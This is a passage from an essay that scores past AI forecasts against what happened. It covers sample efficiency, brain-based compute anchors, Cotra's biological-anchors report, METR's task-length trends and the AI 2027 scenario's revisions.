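These figures leave out everything a child sees and touches. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data than any language model. The two million fibers of the optic nerves each carry some 10 bytes a second, which adds up to about 10¹⁵ bytes over about 16,000 waking hours. Kimi K2's training text, at two bytes a token, is around 3 × 10¹³ bytes, about a thirtieth as much.

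But successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of those bytes add no new information. Blind children also learn to talk at close to the usual age without them. Children surely learn a lot about the physical world from sight, but sight can't be the main reason they learn language from so few words.

In 2023 a group of linguists and computer scientists started BabyLM, a contest to train language models on at most 100 million words. They chose this limit because a child hears about 2 to 7 million words a year, or at most 84 million by age 12. They supplied the text, much of it speech to children, subtitles and simple books, and tested the models on grammar and basic understanding. In a typical grammar question, the model has to assign a higher probability to "the cats are asleep" than to "the cats is asleep".

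On these tests, the winning models of 2023 beat some models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants trained their models on easy text before hard text, as a school would, but this rarely helped much. Changing the network's design and training for longer worked better, and some of the best models went over the same text hundreds of times.

So models can learn English grammar from about as many words as a teenager has heard. A BabyLM model still can't explain photosynthesis or write a program, which most teenagers can at least attempt. In 2024 the organizers also found that entries using more computation generally did better, so part of the improvement came from spending more computation on the same text. That year they let some entrants train on images as well as text, and none of those entries beat the organizers' baseline models. This is only weak evidence that LeCun's missing bytes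 don't explain the gap, because the images were photographs rather than a child's view of the world.

### Equal hours of play

In 2015 DeepMind described an AI system that learned dozens of Atari games from the picture on the screen and did about as well as a professional tester on many of them. The system had played each game for about 38 days, while the tester had practised each for about two hours.

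By 2021 that gap had closed. EfficientZero, from researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley, played 26 Atari games for two hours each. Its median score was 109% of the human tester's, and its mean was about 190% because it far outscored the tester on a few games. It learns to predict what will happen after each action and then practises on its own predictions, so it learns much more from each hour of real play.

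EfficientZero still did much worse than people on some games, and the tester was not a record holder. But the tester already knew useful things about the world, such as that ladders are for climbing. When Berkeley researchers redrew a simple game so that ladders, keys and enemies had meaningless textures, the average time people took to finish it rose from around two minutes to around 20. A good part of people's speed came from this prior knowledge, which is why Chollet wants tests to control for priors.

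### Whether evolution counts as practice

People's head start is harder to assess if it includes evolution, because natural selection has acted on animals' nervous systems in every generation since they first appeared. If that counts as training, a baby has nearly finished training, and it would be fairer to compare it with a pretrained language model meeting a new task than with one whose parameters are random. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution for roughly this reason.

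Evolution can build a lot of ability into an animal. A foal stands within hours of birth, and a young spider spins a web without being taught. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that the genome specifies the wiring behind most animal behavior, and that clever learning plays a smaller part than AI researchers assume.

The size of the genome is the best evidence against this view. The brain's 100 trillion synapses, at 4.7 bits each, would need almost 80,000 times as much storage as the 750 million bytes of human DNA, so the genome can specify general rules for wiring but not the individual connections. Kimi K2's parameters, at 16 bits each, take up about 2 trillion bytes, some 2,700 times the size of the genome, so pretraining can store far more information in a model than evolution could pass on to a baby.

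Evolution also encodes knowledge slowly. Chollet points out that it can record only things that affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time, so most of people's inborn knowledge is ancient and shared with other primates. Around 35 million single letters of DNA differ between humans and chimpanzees, and about half of those changes happened on the human side. A list of them would fit in a few tens of megabytes, and most have no known effect. That leaves no room for inborn knowledge of algebra, driving or English, which are also far too recent to have evolved.

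A small genome doesn't show that evolution contributed little, though. The program that trains a language model is also short, and a few good lines in it can improve the model more than a trillion extra words of training text. The genome's 750 million bytes may hold a compact recipe for learning that took an immense search to find. Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all that animal life measures that search.

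The two sides are therefore partly counting different things. Chollet's formula counts the information a system starts with against it, but leaves out how much it took to find that information. He also separates inborn knowledge about the world, which a fair test should equalize, from inborn strategies for learning. He says the strategies "*are* intelligence", so a test shouldn't correct for them. By that measure people are efficient learners, and evolution explains their efficiency without counting against it.

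How hard it will be to build an equally efficient machine also depends on the search for a recipe. The genome is good evidence that a short one exists, but it gives no reason to expect engineers to find it soon.

### Learning inside a prompt

People who compare pretraining to evolution usually say that a model's real learning happens while it is being used. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, showed that the model could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Whether this counts as learning determines whether a model needs trillions of words to learn or only a dozen examples.

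The examples in a prompt may only remind a model of something it already knows, which is one reason to doubt that the model learns from them. In 2022 researchers replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and on many classification tasks the models did almost as well as before. They were evidently using the examples to recognize the task and the format of the answers. Later work found that larger models follow examples that contradict what they would otherwise answer, so the objection applies less to them.

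A better test uses material that wasn't in the model's training data. Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Other researchers found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. That makes the learning look less like a linguist's, but the model was still learning from the materials rather than recalling its training data.

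ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence still, because its designers deliberately made the games new and kept most of them private. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that never trains its parameters on the test games. It tries short sequences of actions to check guesses about the rules, then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running on one graphics card for nine hours. GPT-6 Astra kept similar notes in its own shorthand, with entries such as "shorten8 to1" for a planned move.

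This counts as learning by Chollet's formula, because the system ends a game with a skill it gained from experience. But the skill is less durable than a person's, since a player who finishes a game on Monday remembers it on Friday, while a model that has lost its context starts again. An agent can keep notes in files and reread them, and it can pass on a skill by copying a file, which no human can do. But a model with a thousand pages of notes about a company has to read them each time it starts work, and it is unclear how well such notes can replace years of practice. METR's hours were hard to interpret because of a similar problem with newcomers and insiders.

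### Does efficiency matter if data are cheap?

Hinton, who thought GPT-4 might already have a better learning algorithm than the brain, has also pointed out that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share what they learned by combining the changes to their parameters. If 10,000 copies work for an hour, the model gains more than a year of experience. People can share what they learn only through speech, writing and demonstration, which is much slower.

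On this view, it hardly matters that a machine needs a thousand times more practice. OpenAI's Dota 2 system beat the world champions after playing the equivalent of 45,000 years of games in about ten months. A professional with 10,000 hours at the game has played for a little over one year, so the system was around 40,000 times less efficient by hours of play.

OpenAI Five could play with only 16 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters. Chollet notes that after OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. In 2019, he also cited a finding that 30 million training situations weren't enough for a self-driving system to learn to drive.

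Self-driving cars support both sides. Waymo has put driverless taxis on the streets of several American cities, so a huge amount of data and a lot of engineering were eventually good enough. But its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads before it opened the service to the general public, while a teenager learns in perhaps 50 hours of driving, a couple of thousand miles at most.

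The rival view is strongest when practice is easy to generate and a program can score it, as with games, code and proofs, and weaker when each lesson is expensive or slow. A company has only one history to learn from, and a drug trial may take years. Running many copies of a system also helps less there, because 10,000 copies can't run 10,000 trials if there are patients for only three. Sample efficiency therefore matters most for work that is slow to check, which is also where METR found agents weakest.

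### Training on less in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers work on sample efficiency directly. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde calls it the most important problem in AI. He trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The network reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, better than many large language models, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and improves its answer over many passes, had reached similar scores in October 2025.

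Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch and entered in the ARC contest, had scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is less than half the contest winner's score, but more than ten times o3's score in April 2025.

These networks can only do ARC puzzles, so they fail the part of Chollet's definition that requires a range of tasks. But they show that a system doesn't need a pretrained language model to make fair progress on a test that language models did poorly on for years.

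Sample efficiency has also improved on ordinary text. NanoGPT Slowrun, a public contest that began in early 2026, gives entrants 100 million tokens and unlimited computation, and ranks them by loss on unseen text. Within weeks, the organizers reported that a group of models trained on those tokens predicted text as well as a standard model trained on a billion. Entrants achieved this tenfold reduction in data mainly by training much larger models than usual, repeating the same text many times, and averaging the predictions of several models.

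Like BabyLM's entrants, they used more computation to learn from less data. Repeating Kimi K2's first stage of training ten times would take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus. Large developers could do that, but nobody has published evidence that the tenfold reduction in data holds with a hundred thousand times as much text.

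## Which measures predicted what AI went on to do

Forecasters have used most of these measures to predict dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the predictions with what happened. In the table, "open" means that the deadline has not passed.

| Measure | Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | GPT-4 will have about 100 trillion | 2021 | About 1.8 trillion, by an unconfirmed estimate |
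| Parameters | Models reach 100 trillion connections within five years | 2023 | Largest published model has 2.8 trillion; open until 2028 |
| Brain's computing power | $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s | 1998 | Right, after inflation, in 2025 |
| Brain's computing power | $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023 | 2001 | About 240 times short |
| Biological anchors | Transformative AI affordable by 2052 (median) | 2020 | Open, but effective compute grew much faster than assumed |
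| Loss, by the direct approach | Transformative AI by 2029 (median) | 2023 | Open |
| Time horizon | Doubles every seven months | March 2025 | Doubled about every 3.6 months |
| Time horizon | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About a working week by November |
| Several measures | The *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 |
| Sample efficiency | High-quality text runs out before 2026 | 2022 | Progress continued, partly on other data |
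| Sample efficiency | o3 scores under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | December 2024 | 3% in April 2025, but another model had 95.8% by late 2026 |

### Parameter counts

Parameter counts have the worst record. The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters was too high by a factor of more than 50. In 2023 it was suggested that models would reach 100 trillion connections within five years. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest model whose developer has published its size. Even if GPT-6 Astra has its rumoured 10 trillion, developers would have to build models ten times larger by 2028 to reach 100 trillion. On unconfirmed figures for both models, parameter counts grew less than sixfold from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, over more than three years.

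The forecast could still come true, but its failure would matter less than the comparison's failure to predict what smaller models can do. If one parameter matched one synapse, models with about 3% of the brain's count should still fall far short of people at demanding intellectual work. K3 is about that size, yet Moonshot reports that in two hours it did work that would take a researcher a week or more. Someone who planned to take AI's abilities seriously only once a model had 100 trillion parameters would still not be doing so.

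### The brain's computing power

Moravec's hardware forecast was surprisingly accurate. In January 2025 Nvidia released a gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The card falls far short on memory, with 32 gigabytes compared with the 100 terabytes Moravec estimated for the brain.

Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 200 times higher, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2023. The best gaming card of that year did about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,599 (close to $1,000 in 2001 money), which was about 240 times less than he expected. Counting the faster low-precision arithmetic of AI chips would shrink the gap but not close it. Kurzweil had argued that such errors hardly matter, since a 240-fold shortfall takes only eight years to make up if computing power per dollar doubles every year.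 If it doubles every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, making up the shortfall takes 20 years.

Neither hardware date predicted when machines would do what brains do. For many years Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges who chatted with both a person and GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. The ability arrived early even though the cheap hardware was late. OpenAI ran the model in a data center and wrote the software without needing to scan a brain.

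In 2022, training compute passed 10²⁴ FLOP, Carlsmith's central figure for a human lifetime. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PaLM was good with language but clearly less capable than an adult, as Cotra had expected of a model trained with that much compute. She had raised the lifetime anchor by four orders of magnitude partly because of that expectation.

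### Cotra's forecast

Cotra's 2020 report deserves the closest look because it broke the forecast into parts that people can check separately. Scott Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had graded a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson had added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

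Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's figures for 2020 to 2025. Cotra's estimates of how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper were close, so she more or less foresaw the rush to build data centers. She didn't account for companies also running each training job for longer. Her large error was assuming that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure is 200%, which means efficiency tripled each year.

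| | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growth per year | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Better methods, gain per year | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute, growth per year | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to close a ten-million-fold gap | 12.6 years | 6.8 years |

The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed gain from methods. The last row is the logarithm of ten million divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth. Methods account for about three-quarters of the underestimate, measured in orders of magnitude.

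Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the model's other main parts. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers could tune their methods to a benchmark more easily than to something as broad as transformative AI.

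The adjustment went the wrong way, but it was only part of the mistake. Even at the unadjusted 16-month rate, the ten-million-fold gap would have taken about 10.5 years to close, much slower than the observed pace. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, and later research found that methods improve faster when the target is harder.

The assumed rate of 3.6 seems to describe only the early years of the forecast. From 2025, Cotra's trends imply about 2.5-fold growth a year. Closing the same gap at that rate would take nearly 18 years, so her error is larger than the comparison suggests.

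The observed rate is also partly an estimate, because it includes the gain from methods. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold a year for that gain would close the ten-million-fold gap in 9.3 years, and Ho's guess of tenfold a year would close it in 4.5. Both imply faster progress than Cotra assumed, so Cotra's rate was clearly too slow, though it isn't clear by how much.

Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, steady growth at each rate would reach the biological anchors in these years:

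| Anchor | FLOP, with 2020 methods | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2033 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2051 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than those in the third column because her trends slow down and eventually reach limits. The dates in the last column could be too early for the same reason, since spending can't keep growing at its recent pace into the 2030s without reaching trillions of dollars.

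By this reckoning, effective compute has passed only the human lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave 5% of the weight, and no transformative AI appeared at that point. Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because METR's measurements show that AI long ago mastered tasks that take people seconds. That inference looks mistaken, because Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, not what tasks it can finish. On the trend above, effective compute hasn't yet reached 10³¹.

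Crox's recalculation moved full automation in Davidson's model from about 2040 to about 2030. Faster growth alone moved it to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², measured with 2022 methods. Crox reasoned that 2024 models could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, and that Davidson's model puts six orders of magnitude between 1% automation and 100%. Crox called the 2.5% hard to ground in evidence, so half of the correction depends on a judgment about what 2024 models could do rather than on measured trends.

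The review finds that critics of the 2020 report were right to varying degrees. Yudkowsky expected a new idea to make the calculation irrelevant, and by early 2026 none had. But he also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner, so the forecast had to be too late either way. Alexander thinks this argument was basically right. nostalgebraist objected that the forecast depended on a few assumed trends, but mentioned methods, which turned out to matter most, only as a secondary example. Marius Hobbhahn, of the evaluation group Apollo Research, did best. In 2022 he guessed that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and warned that the model was overconfident because it treated its most important rates as single fixed numbers.

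Nobody can check the headline date yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived. Alexander judges it against other people's current forecasts, which range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He co-wrote one of the earlier ones, *AI 2027*. By 2022, Cotra had moved her own forecast to 2040. Only the inputs to her original forecast have been properly tested. The direct approach gave 2029 with a similar requirement of about 10³⁴ FLOP, so the two-decade gap between it and Cotra's original forecast came mostly from Epoch AI's downward adjustment and newer trends.

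### Task length

METR's first chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling every seven months across six years of models, and every 104 days among the few models from 2024. Extending both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes gives predictions that can be checked against METR's later measurements.

| Model | Released | Predicted, seven-month doubling | Predicted, 104-day doubling | Measured |
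|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 6.1 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 hours | 9.9 hours | about 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about 6 hours | about 42 hours | about a working week |

The slower trend falls just below METR's range for each of the first three models, and the faster one falls inside it every time. No other measure's past values have predicted its later ones so well. Part of the match comes from METR's switch to its January 2026 test suite, which gave newer models longer horizons than the old one did. METR (2026) said the new suite also narrowed the uncertainty. The top of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

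At the seven-month rate, models would reach tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, in mid-2029. At the recent rate, continuing from GPT-6 Astra, they would get there in the spring of 2027.

Even people who work with these numbers have trouble forecasting them. Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that in January 2026 she expected a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within a month, Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours. She raised her forecast to over 100 hours, which was too high judging by METR's November results. Her first forecast missed because she had leaned towards the long-run trend, and she made the second after one surprising and very noisy measurement.

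*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January suite, predicted a slowdown instead. It argued that the fast growth came from developers scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which can't continue once that training takes a large part of their compute. It expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of doubling every three and a half months would have left models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. A reader pointed out that 80% horizons already seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3. By November 2026 the 50% horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, so the predicted slowdown has not come in 2026, though it could still come in 2027.

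A narrower forecast, of how long a task models can do in a single pass without writing out any reasoning, failed sooner. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by 2030. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, so one model made nearly four years of forecast progress in a few months.

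The measure may also soon stop being useful. Cotra argues that very few jobs are year-long tasks in the way that fixing one bug is an hour-long task. Most large software projects break down into pieces of a few weeks that different people can do. If agents can do 80-hour tasks reliably, some of them could manage while others carry out the pieces, and the horizon might rise sharply without any single agent getting much better. A colleague at METR has suggested timing a team instead of one person working alone. The two times have been nearly the same for METR's tasks so far, but they should differ more as tasks grow beyond a week.

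### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median was 2028 and some other authors' medians were later. Kokotajlo already had a good record. His 2021 forecast of the next five years read, four years later, like a rather garbled history of what had happened.

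Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 1 means the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The combined figure was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update had raised it to about 75% by July 2026.

At 65% of the pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32, so the scenario's events would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to late 2028.

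| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth in 80% time horizon | 1 | 0.66 or 1.04 |

The same time-horizon measurements give two different scores, depending on the curve they are compared with. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the actual model.

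The weakest area was "uplift", meaning how much faster AI makes a company's own research. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which aren't direct evidence of what AI does in the real world. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction. Revenue is a fair answer to part of the objection, since customers pay for what AI does for them, though they may also pay for what they hope it will do.

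The AI Futures Project kept revising its forecasts during 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

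They therefore began to rely more on uplift. Their method extrapolates the part of the speedup above 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive, that part is 0.5. Doubling it once gives 1, which means engineers are twice as productive. Doubling it twice more gives 4, which means they are five times as productive.

Then in November, METR assessed Anthropic and estimated a twofold acceleration, about 80% of it due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, they had published forecasts from their model that gave so large a speedup by then less than a 4% chance. That was the result even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group.

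All of the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given even odds of its arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Several calculations support the date:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
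|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in productivity per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

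These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because all of them use either METR's assessment or Anthropic's reports about itself. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's figure. If the figure were 1.3, the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's 80% share would be a speedup of only about 1.24, which is hardly surprising.

nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic's models sped up when the company scaled up reinforcement learning, would also take most of the urgency out of the update. In the other direction, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep the speedup from growing. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

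Estimates put uplift at 17% of its predicted value in February and five months ahead of schedule in November. It is probably both changing very fast and very hard to measure. The February figure was the authors' own estimate for AI companies in general, and the November one came from METR's work inside a single company.

### Sample efficiency

Forecasts based on sample efficiency rarely included dates. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus listed deep learning's need for large amounts of data first among ten limitations, and argued that the field would also need other techniques to reach general intelligence. In 2022, however, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They said progress might then slow unless models learned more from each word or developers found new sources of data.

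Developers trained reasoning models on the models' own successful attempts at problems, so the supply of practice no longer depended on what people had written. Models went on to score nearly perfectly on all three ARC tests and began producing new mathematics. A forecaster who looked only at how much more text models need than children would not have expected any of this by 2026.

Chollet's record is the most interesting here because he made predictions about particular tests. When he launched a contest on his puzzles in June 2024, the organizers said that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. Six months later, o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzles. Chollet called that a breakthrough but predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and it scored about 3%. He was right about what that model lacked, but the gap didn't last as long as he expected. ARC Prize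 also expected AI to need far more exploration than people to finish ARC-AGI-3, but that expectation held for less than six months.

Marcus's claim is harder to judge. Developers have supplemented plain text prediction with reinforcement learning, tools, and programs that check answers, so he could fairly say the field did what he asked. Critics could reply that most of these additions are still deep learning.

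### How much the scores are worth

Hindsight makes some of these forecasts look better than they were. In March 2025 nobody could know whether the 104-day trend or the seven-month trend would hold, and Kwa and colleagues had good reason to prefer the one with more data. Choosing the faster trend now because it fits gives task length more credit than its users earned at the time. Moravec's forecast also benefits from hindsight. His hardware date came true partly because he scaled up the retina by volume, and scaling by neurons would have given a date many years earlier.

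Forecasters can also adjust inputs as events come in. In its spring update, the AI Futures Project cut the time horizon it thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about half a year. The revision was reasonable, and the group published its reasons. But a forecasting model with several such inputs can always be adjusted to match the latest data, so its fit to the past is weak support for its next prediction. The November miss is better evidence about the model because the group had given a specific number beforehand.

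The milestones are often vague. AI reaches the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher milestone when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. No company will face that choice, so people will disagree about when AI reached it. OpenAI set itself the goal of a "research intern" in the fall of 2025, then judged by its own definition and measurements that it had succeeded. Its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will raise the same problem.

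Some forecasts also depend on a condition that may not hold. The November forecasts of 2027 assume no deliberate slowdown, but AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model and introduced a two-week wait for AI self-improvement. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters can blame the delay, and nobody will be able to show whether they are right.

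A measure's trend can also predict its later values well without showing much about what AI does at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. Naam's comparison also supports this, although much of the gap he found may come from different ways of counting hours.

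Cotra made one forecast about real effects that people can nearly settle. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of the year. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it probably couldn't do so. Neither outcome would prove a 10% forecast wrong, so judging whether someone's probabilities are accurate requires many such forecasts.

### Events that no measure dated

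In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both had argued from general views about how smoothly AI improves, because no trend in parameters, compute or loss predicted when AI would win the medal.

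AI's new mathematics of 2026 surprised forecasters in much the same way. Nobody had predicted the loss at which it would appear. Task length doesn't help predict such results either, because METR can't time a person on a proof that nobody has found.

Earlier trends also gave no sign of reasoning models, which roughly doubled the growth rate of the Epoch Capabilities Index starting in 2024. Measures of task length reflected the change within months of the models' arrival.
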